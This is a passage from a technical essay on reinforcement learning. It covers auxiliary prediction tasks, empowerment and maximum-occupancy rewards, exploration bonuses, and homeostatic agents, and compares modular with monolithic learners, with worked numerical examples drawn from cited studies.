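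Suppose a single state always leads back to itself and the discount factor is 0.9. In a simplified version of their model, with a large number of value predictions and no reward, the state's feature φ changes at the rate −(1 − 0.9)φ. After 50 units of time, it has shrunk to e⁻⁵ of its original size, which is less than 1 percent. If the network also has to predict the returns from many made-up rewards, drawn at random for each state, and these together push the feature up at a constant rate of 0.2, the feature settles at 0.2/0.1 = 2 instead of vanishing.

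Lyle and colleagues tested this idea on five Atari games and a version of *Pong* without negative rewards. Predicting random rewards generally worked well in games with sparse rewards, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. It also helped in games with frequent rewards, which they had not expected from the theory, though learning in *Seaquest* was unstable.

These agents predicted random rewards but didn't pursue them, and such rewards wouldn't be worth pursuing anyway. This is some of the clearest evidence that an auxiliary task can help without giving the agent a worthwhile second aim. The network benefits from having to tell states apart, almost regardless of what it predicts.

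But the choice of prediction can matter when the network has room for only a few features. In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) compared two common choices, observation reconstruction, which predicts the next image, and self-prediction, which predicts the network's own features for the next state. Their analysis of simple linear networks shows that reconstruction can fill the features with whatever accounts for most of the image, even if the reward depends on something else. Self-prediction still allows a solution in which the features capture the value exactly.

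They then ran 30 trials of each method on five small games modelled on Atari. Adding either task never gave worse results than the standard algorithm DQN and often gave better ones, and self-prediction beat reconstruction in three of the games. In the game with the sparsest reward, a version of *Seaquest*, reconstruction did much better when it alone trained the features than when the task reward trained them too. Neither task had a clear advantage over DQN when the researchers added moving images from another game to the input, which gave the side tasks plenty to predict that didn't matter for the score.

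### When auxiliary losses help and when they hurt

If auxiliary tasks make up for a weak learning signal, they should help most where the agent fails without them. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested this with a game in which an agent and chance take turns, in random order, to add digits to a binary number. The agent earns 1 if the final number is divisible by k, and otherwise nothing. To play well it has to keep track of the remainder, which it can work out from the digits but never sees. The side task was to predict the true remainder, using answers that an ordinary agent wouldn't have. A score of 1 is the best possible:

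| k | Score with task reward alone | Change with the side task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 |

The side task added more when the score without it was lower. Part of this is unavoidable, because an agent at 0.97 has little left to gain. Still, the side task brought every score to at least 0.89, and the same network could track the remainder perfectly when Allchin trained it directly on the answers. The agents had enough memory but didn't learn how to use it from the reward alone.

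In two of the simpler games, Allchin replaced the side task with a bonus of a kind that Ng and colleagues proved doesn't change the best policy. The network learned the hidden state about as well as it had with the side task, so in those games more frequent information about the original goal helped about as much as adding a second one.

An uninformative side task, predicting the current digit, added nothing in the simpler games and sometimes lowered the score. In another test, with k = 5, the agent received a hint that revealed the remainder on about one step in ten. The hint alone brought the score to 0.90, and also having to predict the hint raised the score only to 0.93. Predicting the hint helped more on sequences much longer than those in training, raising the score from 0.61 to 0.80.

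*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), however, describes a 2016 navigation experiment in which agents did better when they had to predict the depth of a scene than when they received a depth map as input. The network learned something from predicting depth that it did not learn from the depth map alone.

With large simulated robots, the benefit of side tasks can be uneven. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025), agents without a self-prediction task failed completely to control a humanoid and struggled with a dog. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a similar task was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. Its tentative explanation is again that the side task preserves information when the reward carries little. Even reward prediction, which helped UNREAL, sharply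 reduced performance when *DeepMDP* (2019) used it as the only side task in *Seaquest*.

Some of the harm comes from competition for the shared layers. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) examined 2,000 trials in which a robot planned its movements with a learned model of the world. Training the model to predict the hand's position helped most when the object had to move less than 4 centimetres and hurt when the object had to move more than 13. Training it to predict only the object's position hurt when the object barely had to move and helped at distances between 4 and 13 centimetres. Predicting both avoided the losses at long distances. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) addresses this competition by putting an extra layer between the shared representation and the self-prediction task, so that the task constrains the representation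 less.

Other failures are not caused by the representation lacking a rich enough signal. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), predicting the next observation made agents slightly steadier in familiar settings, but they still did badly on new layouts.

These results fit the rival view. *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* also found that prediction tasks are especially helpful in networks with limited resources. But Allchin's agents had a large enough network and still needed help as the problem became harder. So a better learner may need fewer side tasks on today's problems but need them again on harder ones.

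*Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2022) used an evolutionary search to look for the best combination of several prediction losses as side tasks for agents that learn from images. Even with the best combination, agents did not meaningfully outperform those that used only well-chosen image augmentation. Augmentation trains the network on altered copies of each image, such as slightly shifted ones, which makes the data more varied without adding an objective.

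## Empowerment and other rewards that ignore the task

The rewards discussed so far mostly serve a task, and researchers judge them by the task score. Some researchers have looked instead for a reward that would suit almost any agent in any world. One proposal rewards an agent for having many options, and another rewards it for using them.

### Counting options

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed the first of these. An agent's empowerment is the greatest amount of information that its next n actions can carry to what it observes n steps later:

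𝔈 = max I(A; S), taken over all probability distributions p(a).

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is the observation that follows, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. Because p(a) ranges over every way the agent could choose among these sequences, empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does.

In a world without randomness, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in a survey also titled *Empowerment*. Suppose an agent on a grid sees only its own position and can stay put or move one square in any of four directions. In the open, it can reach 13 squares in two steps: its own, the four next to it and the eight that are two steps away. It can reach only five in a long corridor one square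 wide, and only one at the bottom of a pit it can't climb out of.

| Starting square | Squares within 1 step | Empowerment | Squares within 2 steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Middle of a corridor | 3 | 1.58 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| End of a corridor | 2 | 1 bit | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Pit | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent whose reward is the empowerment of each square it visits will therefore head for open ground and stay away from the pit.

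The maximum in the formula matters because several action sequences can end on the same square. On open ground there are 25 two-step sequences, and five of them bring the agent back to where it started. If the agent chose all 25 equally often, its final position would carry only 3.54 bits. It reaches the maximum of 3.70 bits by picking one sequence for each of the 13 squares and using those 13 equally often.

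Randomness lowers empowerment. If a floor is so slippery that the agent slides to a random neighbouring square whatever it does, the agent can end up in many places, but its actions don't affect which one, so its empowerment is zero. A noisy television that the agent can't control adds no empowerment for the same reason.

### A stand-in for future reward

Klyubin and colleagues start from a biological version of the sparse-reward problem. An animal's death gives an evolving species very little information about which of its many actions were mistakes, and the animal itself can't learn from it. They suggest that a general measure of how well placed the animal is could guide it in the meantime, and they summarize the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Players of the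 board game Othello improved once they understood the value of having many possible moves.

Salge and colleagues add the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open. But they point out that an agent driven by empowerment won't seek a goal that offers few options. In the worm world of Singh and colleagues, for example, the food was at the dead ends of corridors. An agent that counted only the positions it could reach would have little reason to go there.

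Empowerment can also favour useless control. Klyubin and colleagues used it as the fitness measure in an evolutionary search for an agent's sensors. They note that such a search would remove the eyes of an animal living in total darkness if eyes carried a penalty. But if the animal could produce flashes of light and see them, the search would keep both abilities, whether or not the flashes were useful.

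Empowerment's usefulness also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In a maze of 100 squares described by Salge and colleagues, five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, corresponding to 11 to 46 reachable squares. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent can reach every square from every other, so they all have an empowerment of 6.64 bits and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Empowerment therefore gives useful guidance only when the agent's reach is short compared with its world. Similarly, in the planning experiment of Sorg and colleagues, an internal reward stopped helping once the agent could plan all the way to the food.

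### From small grids to building a house

Calculating empowerment exactly soon becomes impractical as the horizon grows. With five actions and a horizon of ten steps, there are 9,765,625 possible action sequences, and if the environment is random, the agent also needs the probability of every outcome of each sequence. Most experiments have therefore used small grids or simple machines. In a standard test where a cart balances a pole, agents driven by empowerment keep the pole upright, because from there a small push can send it either way.

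*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids listing action sequences by training two policies. The first learns a range of skills, and a classifier predicts from later states which skill the agent was using. If its predictions are reliable, the skills lead to different futures. For instance, eight equally likely skills with outcomes that never overlap would show that the agent has at least 3 bits of empowerment. The second policy receives this empowerment estimate as its reward and learns to reach states from which many skills lead to distinct outcomes.

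They tested the method in Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights enemies. With no reward for any of these things, the agents learned early in training to make and use tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

The designers chose to count only the agent's control over its inventory, because an agent that valued control over its health might learn skills for making itself ill. Gathering resources follows almost directly from this choice. Staying alive follows less directly. The reward doesn't include health or enemies, but a dead agent can't change its inventory.

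Skill-based estimates measure only the control that the agent's current skills give it, which may be far below the maximum. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) train a set of skills to maximize this control, using only recordings of earlier behaviour. They find that in a world without randomness, two skills count as completely different if their paths never share a state, even if they run side by side. They therefore add a little noise to the actions, so that skills must lead to clearly separate places to count as different.

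Garg and colleagues then added their estimate of empowerment to the training of agents that had to reach distant goals for a sparse reward, and it improved exploration. This mixes objectives, but empowerment helps with the task by directing exploration towards places that open up further possibilities, such as the location of a key, and away from dead ends.

### Survival for the sake of variety

An agent that seeks options doesn't have to use them. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it may stay in a small area with many reachable states. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed an alternative called the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards variety in what the agent actually does. The value of a state s is

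V(s) = 𝔼[Σ γᵗ (α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ))],

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The first term rewards varied actions and the second rewards varied results of those actions. The weights α and β set their balance.

The formula contains no reward for food or for staying alive. A dead agent can do only one thing forever, which has zero entropy, so the agent usually avoids death. How strongly it does so depends on how many safe actions it has. Suppose that α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9, and that one available action is fatal while the others leave the agent where it was. With eight safe actions, the future is worth about 20.8, and the best policy chooses the fatal action about once in a billion steps. With a single safe action, the agent can get entropy only by sometimes risking the fatal one, so the best policy chooses it on about one step in six.

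In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), the agent seeks food because it needs energy to keep doing different things. The paper describes this as the reverse of the usual view, that curiosity evolved because it leads to reward.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in a world of four rooms, each with a little food in a corner. Their agent wandered through all four, but went straight to food when its energy was low. An agent that maximized food spent most of its time near one source. In another test, a mouse had to reach food guarded by a cat. The mouse often lured the cat around an obstacle and then ran to the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A mouse that received a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive went clockwise in about 90 percent of cases.

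They also trained a simulated four-legged robot using SAC with the task reward set to zero, leaving only the bonus for random action. The robot learned to keep its balance and walk, and sometimes jumped or spun. When the arena contained a food source, the robot first went directly to it and then made random excursions. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extended the principle to agents that can't observe everything. These agents also switched between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and beliefs.

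These agents behaved in more varied ways than agents rewarded for food or survival. The comparisons can't show that they survived better, because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the other agents' actions just random enough for the average lifetimes of the two groups to match.

These experiments also do not directly favour mixtures of drives. Empowerment is a single quantity, and the maximum occupancy principle adds its two weighted terms into a single quantity. In Crafter, one objective produced all the behaviours that an observer might attribute to separate drives for tools, shelter and safety. Several kinds of purposeful behaviour are therefore not enough to show that an agent has several drives.

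### An alarm and a lively display

Rewards that ignore the task can also miss something worth knowing. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a simple machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice:

- If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off.
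- If it plays, it never gets that answer, but the display stays on. The agent's buttons control which digit appears, and a fair coin toss decides the colour.

The agent can hear the alarm either way. After the first step, observations of the display and the alarm alternate.

Viteri and colleagues judge exploration by asking whether an agent could use its own records to imitate the records it would have obtained by acting differently. An agent that inspected can do this by generating digits and colours with the right probabilities, since it knows how the display works, and copying the alarm signals from its own records. An agent that played cannot imitate the inspection answer, because silence so far is compatible with both a later alarm and no alarm. If an agent inspects with probability s, its worst-case error in imitating the answer is (1 − s)/2, however long it listens. An agent that never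 inspects has an error of 1/2, no better than a coin toss.

Three common kinds of reward nevertheless lead the agent to play.

One such reward is a count-based bonus. There are four possible observations, and in the version studied here, the pseudo-count of each is the number of times it has appeared plus one. After inspecting, the agent sees the same blank observation almost every time, so the bonus keeps shrinking and the agent can earn at most 22 over 100 steps. If it plays instead, it can spread its observations over more types and earn at least 24. Viteri and colleagues prove that playing is best for every horizon of at least 64 steps.

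Surprise rewards have the same effect for a different reason. At the first step, inspecting gives 2 bits of surprise, one from the answer and one from a random colour that comes with it. Playing also gives 2 bits, from a meaningless label chosen at random from four. After that, the agent that played gets another bit from a random colour each time it looks at the display, while the agent that inspected sees a blank display and gets nothing. Playing is therefore best for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

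Random colours do not add to empowerment, but the agent's control over the digit adds 1 bit at every display step. Playing therefore yields an average of half a bit per step and inspecting yields none, so a reward that is immune to noise can still draw the agent to a control from which it learns nothing.

The maximum occupancy principle fails in a separate example, where one action reveals a hidden bit and another leads at random to one of two uninformative states. With α = β = 1, the best policy under the principle makes all three outcomes equally likely, so the agent reads the bit only a third of the time.

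The standard behind these results is strict. In the paper's set-up, the prior probability that the alarm never rings is one half, and each longer delay is half as likely as the one before. A playing agent that has heard nothing at ten alarm steps can put the chance of a later alarm at about one in a thousand. That would be good enough for many purposes, but the inspecting agent has the advantage of knowing immediately and with certainty.

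### When rewards for learning do better

Information gain, the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty, gives no reward for the display's known randomness. Neither does the Brier reward, which sums the squared changes in the probabilities the agent assigns to the possible worlds. Both rewards favour inspecting, for any finite number of steps and any discount factor below 1.

However, this preference disappears if the agent adds up its rewards forever without discounting. The alarm carries 2 bits of uncertainty in total. Inspecting gives the agent one of them immediately, but listening forever also yields 2 bits on average, so playing and inspecting tie.

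Two similar rewards do well on the alarm but fail elsewhere. They measure each change in belief by the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities, or by the squared differences between their square roots, known as the Hellinger measure. In another example by Viteri and colleagues, an agent can learn four hidden bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never find out the fourth. These are the undiscounted totals:

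| Reward | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3 |

Under the absolute measure, the agent earns 1 for learning the answer to any evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so it earns more from three small lessons than from one large lesson that includes them all. With information gain and the Brier reward, the expected total depends only on the agent's beliefs at the start and at the end, so the agent gains nothing by splitting up what it learns.

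Viteri and colleagues prove more generally that, for these two rewards, any strict improvement in exploration increases the undiscounted total if there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations and the agent initially gives every world a positive probability. The theorem doesn't cover the alarm because the alarm's delay can take infinitely many values. Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that increases with every strict improvement in any set of worlds, but no algorithm can calculate it in general.

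All these results concern policies that maximize a reward perfectly, not how agents perform while learning. A learner that restarts many times might inspect in some episodes and store the answer, even if its final policy always plays. The alarm example therefore doesn't contradict the Atari experiments, where bonuses helped agents collect useful experience during training.

The example does show how an added reward can harm an agent that already knows how to pursue its task. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for correctly stating, right after the first step, whether the alarm will ever ring. With only this reward, it would inspect the alarm, which raises its expected score from 0.5 to 1. Now suppose it also receives a one-step empowerment reward over 100 steps. Playing with the display earns 50 bits more than inspecting the alarm, so if each bit is worth more than 0.01 points, the best policy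 is to play.

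## Agents that keep several bodily needs in balance

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent earns reward by bringing internal variables, such as blood sugar and temperature, closer to their ideal values. The agent has several needs by design, so researchers can compare a single learner that serves all of them with a separate learner for each. A group at Princeton made this comparison in 2022, in the most direct test so far of "one self" against "several".

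### Reward as a return to balance

The theory comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Each of N internal variables has a current level hᵢ and an ideal level hᵢ*, its set-point. The distance of the whole body from its set-points is

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

and the reward at each step is the amount by which this distance falls:

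rₜ = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁).

Keramati and Gutkin call D the "drive", following an older theory in psychology. D measures the body's total imbalance. The agent may or may not come to pursue balance for its own sake.

The exponents n and m determine how the needs interact. Suppose n = 4, m = 2, and the agent is 2 units short of food and lacks nothing else. Its imbalance is √(2⁴) = 4. One unit of food lowers this to 1, so the reward is 3. If the agent were 3 units short, the same food would lower the imbalance from 9 to 4, for a reward of 5, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier agent. If the agent is 2 units short of food and also 3 units short of water, the same food lowers the imbalance only from 9.85 to 9.06, for a reward of 0.79. A strong need therefore makes relieving another need less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin chose exponents with n > m > 1 because they reproduce these patterns.

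They also proved that an agent that maximizes this reward keeps its body as stable as possible, provided that it discounts the future. With discrete steps, the reason is visible from writing out the return:

Σ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The starting imbalance D₀ is fixed, so the agent can raise its return only by lowering later imbalances. If γ were 1, the imbalances between the start and the end would cancel, so an agent could nearly starve without reducing its return, as long as it recovered by the end.

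The formula differs only by a factor of γ from the bonuses that Ng and colleagues proved leave the best policy unchanged. With that factor, the reward would be Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁, and the return over an endless life would be D₀ whatever the agent did, so the agent would have no reason to eat.

An agent of this kind can also learn to act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same signal. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had prepared for the alcohol's effect. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent could either warm itself when the signal came or do nothing. It learned to warm itself, as the animals had, because doing so led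 to less total imbalance over the following day.

The body has many needs, but this is still single-reward learning.

### One learner against four

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested whether agents do better if the needs stay separate for longer. The agent moves on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner of a square ten steps wide. The resources never run out. At each step the agent moves in one of four directions, and the level of each need rises by the amount of its resource at the new location and falls by 0.004. All four levels start at 0.5 and have a set-point of 5. The agent sees its own levels and the resources in the nine squares around it. It has a single lifetime of 30,000 steps and has to learn during it.

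The monolithic agent is a standard deep Q-network (DQN), which learns a value for each direction from the combined reward above, with n = 4 and m = 2. The modular agent has four such networks, which all receive the same observations, but each network's reward is based on only one need. The modular agent adds up the four values for each direction and moves in the direction with the highest total. The monolithic network has layers of 1,024 units and the four modules have layers of 500, so each agent has about 1.09 million parameters.

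Dulberg and colleagues first made sure that the monolithic agent could do the task. By the end of its life, it held its needs close to whatever set-points they chose. They also tuned its settings, including the discount factor, and used the same settings for the modular agent. They scored each agent by the total distance of its four needs from their set-points, averaged over the second half of its life.

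Dulberg and colleagues first compared how much random exploration each agent needed. Both agents began by moving at random and then gradually reduced the share of random moves to 1 percent, over a phase that lasted from a single step to 10,000 steps. The monolithic agent did better with longer phases. The modular agent hardly needed the phase, and with a single step it did at least as well as the best monolithic agents. The proposed explanation is that when one module pursues a reward it already knows about, the other modules get to explore. While the food module leads the agent to food, for example, the water module gets experience of places it would not have led the agent to.

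This exploration still involved some imposed randomness, since 1 percent of 30,000 steps is about 300 random moves. But the monolithic agent made just as many and did worse.

In the second comparison, Dulberg and colleagues held one need at 20, a level the agents had never experienced, from step 15,000, halfway through the run. The modular agent kept the other three needs steady, but the monolithic agent lost control of them and did not clearly recover. Even before the change, it had overshot its set-points and taken longer to settle than the modular agent.

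The group's longer journal paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), extends the comparison to a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without a special mechanism, coped better with changing worlds, and kept their needs in better balance as the number of needs grew. The paper suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves".

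### The same needs but different rewards

Both agents in these experiments have the same needs, and both are scored on all of them. The experiments therefore compare two ways of organizing a learner, and neither agent has only one goal. If four modules beat one network, that could explain why selection would favor dividing up the work of learning, but not why it would favor adding needs that the evaluation objective lacks.

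To test whether several drives beat one, researchers would need an evaluation objective, such as length of life, that doesn't already list the needs. They could then compare agents rewarded only for surviving with agents rewarded for food, water and warmth. The foraging worlds in which Singh and colleagues found a thirst penalty are closer to such a test, because drinking added nothing to fitness there.

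Even as a test of organization, the preprint's comparison has a flaw, because dividing the reward also changed it. When all four needs are 2 units off, the combined formula gives √(4 × 2⁴) = 8. Each module computes √(2⁴) = 4 for its own need, and the four add up to 16. This is more than a difference of scale. The table shows the reward for improving one need by one unit, according to the preprint's formulas:

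| Needs before the improvement | Need that improves | Monolithic agent's reward | Module's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four 2 units off | Any one | 1.00 | 3 |
| One 3 off, one 1 off, two satisfied | The one 3 off | 4.93 | 5 |
| One 3 off, one 1 off, two satisfied | The one 1 off | 0.06 | 1 |
| Three 2 off, one satisfied | One of the three | 1.18 | 3 |
| Three 2 off, one fixed at 15 above its set-point | One of the three | 0.03 | 3 |

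Each of these changes improves the score by one unit, and the modules' rewards come closer to treating these changes equally. The monolithic agent gets a large reward for dealing with its worst need and very little for dealing with a minor one, so its reward matches the score less well.

The last two rows matter most, because they describe the test at step 15,000. A need fixed at 20 is 15 units above its set-point and adds 15⁴ = 50,625 to the sum under the square root. It can never improve, so it earns no reward itself, but it cuts the monolithic agent's reward for improving any other need to about one thirty-fifth of what it was. The three modules with working needs get exactly the same reward as before. All the networks also receive the unfamiliar level as an input, so both agents had to cope with that, but only the monolithic agent's reward for improving the other needs shrank. Its collapse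 may have more to do with the square root than with having one self.

The problem would get worse with more needs. With eight needs, all 2 units off, the combined imbalance is 11.3 and the separate imbalances add up to 32. Improving one need by a unit would then earn a monolithic agent 0.68, down from 1 with four needs, but would still earn a module 3. In any study that used these formulas with more needs, the effect of modules would be hard to separate from the effect of the monolithic agent's shrinking reward.

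*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* avoids the difficulty by measuring distance as the sum of squared deviations, without a root. The combined reward is then exactly the sum of the separate rewards, so an experimenter could compare one learner with several without changing anything else. The study itself tested only monolithic agents, which controlled the eight joints of a simulated four-legged body and learned to walk to two kinds of food and keep two nutrients in balance. Changing the weights on the two nutrients changed the agents' long-term diet accordingly. One learner with a single combined reward can therefore manage competing needs in a much more complicated body than a dot on a grid, although here it had only two needs to balance rather than four.

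The discount factor also limits what the Princeton preprint can show. Dulberg and colleagues used γ = 0.5 because the monolithic agent did best with it, which made the comparison fair to that agent. But at this value, the next ten steps carry 99.9 percent of the weight in the return. Neighbouring resources are ten steps apart, and a need at its set-point would take 1,250 steps to run out, so neither agent could plan for a coming shortage the way Keramati and Gutkin's agent prepared for the alcohol. An agent at one resource has almost no incentive to set out for another, and it benefits from anything that keeps it moving, as the modules' disagreements may do. A more far-sighted agent might gain less from those disagreements.

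Finally, the modular agent gets more information than the monolithic one. After each step it receives a separate reward for each of the four needs, while the monolithic agent receives only their combination and has to work out which need was responsible. A useful control would be a single network that predicts the four rewards separately, as an auxiliary task, but chooses its moves by the combined value. If it matched the modular agent, the advantage would come from the more detailed feedback rather than from having separate modules.

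### Why adding up selfish advice can fail

Researchers had known for two decades that the voting rule in the Princeton experiment has a weakness. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent that, like the modular agent, has modules that each learn their own values and a central arbitrator that picks the action with the highest sum. The agent as a whole behaves optimally if the modules learn with Sarsa, which values each action by what the agent will actually do next. It can behave suboptimally if they use Q-learning, because each module then values an action as if it alone would choose every later action.

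*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) showed that adding up the modules' values can leave an agent stuck. In the earlier example, the agent can reach food worth 1 on the left or water worth 1 on the right, but not both. Suppose it can also wait where it is. Going left or right has a total value of 1. The food module values waiting as if the agent will go left at the next step, and the water module values it as if the agent will go right. With γ = 0.9, each module values waiting at 0.9, for a total of 1.8, so the agent waits. The totals are the same at every later step, so it waits forever.

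This resembles the old story of the donkey that starves between hay and water because it can't choose, except that the two options don't have to be equally good. If the hay is worth 1 and the water only 0.8, waiting is worth 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, which is still more than the hay. Laroche and colleagues also point out that random actions don't fix the problem, because it is in the values themselves.

With two equal goals, the trap, which is the modular agent's best-known weakness, appears only when the discount factor γ is above 0.5. The Princeton preprint compares the two designs only at γ = 0.5, a value that was chosen to suit the monolithic agent but also happened to keep the modular one out of the trap. Even at a higher γ, the trap would be less severe there than in an either-or choice, because the agent can visit one resource after another.

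The problem has two straightforward repairs, each with a drawback. The modules can compute their values as if the agent will act at random from the next step on. Those values then add up correctly, but the agent becomes short-sighted. Alternatively, the modules can compute their values as if the agent will take the actions the whole group selects, as Russell and Zimdars proposed. Laroche and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to Q-learning by one agent on the summed reward if every module observes the full state. If the modules observe only parts of the state, learning may not converge.

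A modular agent whose modules all make the same predictions about what will happen next has the same values as a monolithic agent. Any lasting difference in behaviour between the two designs must come from modules that predict the future incorrectly, from parts of the world that some modules receive no information about, or from the way neural networks learn. None of these changes what the agent is supposed to achieve.

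### Splitting one score into many parts

Dividing up the reward can help even when the agent has only one goal. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) split ordinary game scores into parts. Their network has a separate output, or head, for each part, and the agent acts on the sum of these outputs.

The first test of the Hybrid Reward Architecture was a 10×10 grid with ten possible places for fruit, five of which held fruit in any episode. The architecture had one head for each place and learned clearly better than DQN. Both used the same network and learned from experience collected by a randomly moving agent, so the advantage came from giving the network simpler things to learn, not from better exploration. The value of one fruit depends only on where the agent is and whether that fruit is still there, while a single value for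 the whole task also depends on which other fruits remain.

This suggests a second explanation for the Princeton results, besides modules taking one another to new places. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* also attributes part of the modular agents' success to more efficient representation.

In the fruit test, the architecture did best with the repair that assumes random behaviour after the next step, while DQN did best with the usual assumption of optimal behaviour. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that summing the heads doesn't generally lead to the best policy, but they accept a slightly wrong target because the network can learn it much more easily. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes RD², a later method that keeps the separate heads but computes all their targets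 using the action with the highest estimated total value.

The larger test was *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. It has more than 150 objects and was one of the harder Atari games at the time. The Hybrid Reward Architecture scored above human level, but its designers helped it considerably by deciding how to split the score and by processing the screen so that the network received object positions instead of raw pixels. To see how much the processing alone contributed, they also ran A3C, the algorithm underneath UNREAL, on similarly processed screens.

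Unlike UNREAL's side tasks, the heads in this architecture determine the agent's actions for as long as it plays. If a designer stopped awarding points for one kind of object, the head for that object would keep favouring actions that reach it until further training changed its output. In that sense the agent does have many separate pursuits, but each is a part of the score, which the designer split only because the parts are easier to learn. An optimizer that selects for one objective could favour such an agent without favouring any aim outside that objective.

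### Reweighting values when needs change

Keeping a separate value for each need may also help when the importance of the needs changes. Suppose an agent has learned that going left brings 4 units of food and going right brings 3 units of water. If both count equally, it goes left. If water becomes twice as important, an agent with separate values doubles the water value to 6 and goes right at once. An agent that stored only the totals, 4 and 3, has to learn new totals.

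The monolithic agents in the Princeton experiment could observe their own need levels and learn different values for each, so they weren't in this position. Reweighting helps an agent mainly when its priorities change in a way it has never experienced.

Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, examine how the brain might do this. They begin with the problem that Russell and Zimdars identified, and name the Princeton agents as having it. In their example, an animal makes two choices in a row and can get two kinds of juice, which count equally. Going left first is worth 3.5 and going right first is worth 4.5, but Q-learning modules value both at 5. Each module's value assumes that the second move will be the one that brings the most of its own juice, and the animal can make only one of these moves. The animal therefore chooses between left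 and right at random, though right is better.

Replacing Q-learning with Sarsa makes the values safe to add but no longer safe to keep, because Sarsa ties every value to what the agent currently does. While the agent is after the first juice, its estimates for the second deteriorate because they come from behaviour that mostly ignores the second. In Mahajan and Seymour's simulations with shifting priorities, these values swung up and down, and the agent couldn't rely on them when its priorities changed back.

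Their solution changes the objective so that the agent maximizes its reward minus a penalty for departing from a default way of behaving, such as choosing at random. Under this objective, modules can learn separately and the agent can combine their values into an exactly optimal policy. In the simulations, the values stayed stable as priorities shifted.

The result is exact when the rewards are combined by a soft version of taking the larger one, but only approximate when the agent is meant to maximize a weighted sum of food and water. Mahajan and Seymour also tested adding the rewards within the same framework, and this too did better than adding ordinary Q-learning values.

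This is a better argument for separate values than the Princeton experiments provide, because it identifies something a single stored total can't do. The argument applies when priorities shift faster than the agent can relearn. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, the learned reward function handled a similar problem by storing when objects would swap values. Reweighting doesn't require knowing the timing, but the agent still has to receive its new priorities.

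### Taking turns between curiosity and reward

The agents described so far add their needs together. In *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, Peterson and Verstynen (2022) propose keeping curiosity and reward entirely separate and letting them compete for control. Their agent explores only to learn and seeks reward only for its own sake, whereas most methods explore to find more reward later.

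One policy maximizes reward R and the other maximizes information value E, a measure of how much an observation changes the agent's memory. At each step, the agent compares what it last received of each:

- If R ≥ E − η, it follows the reward policy.
- Otherwise it follows the curiosity policy.

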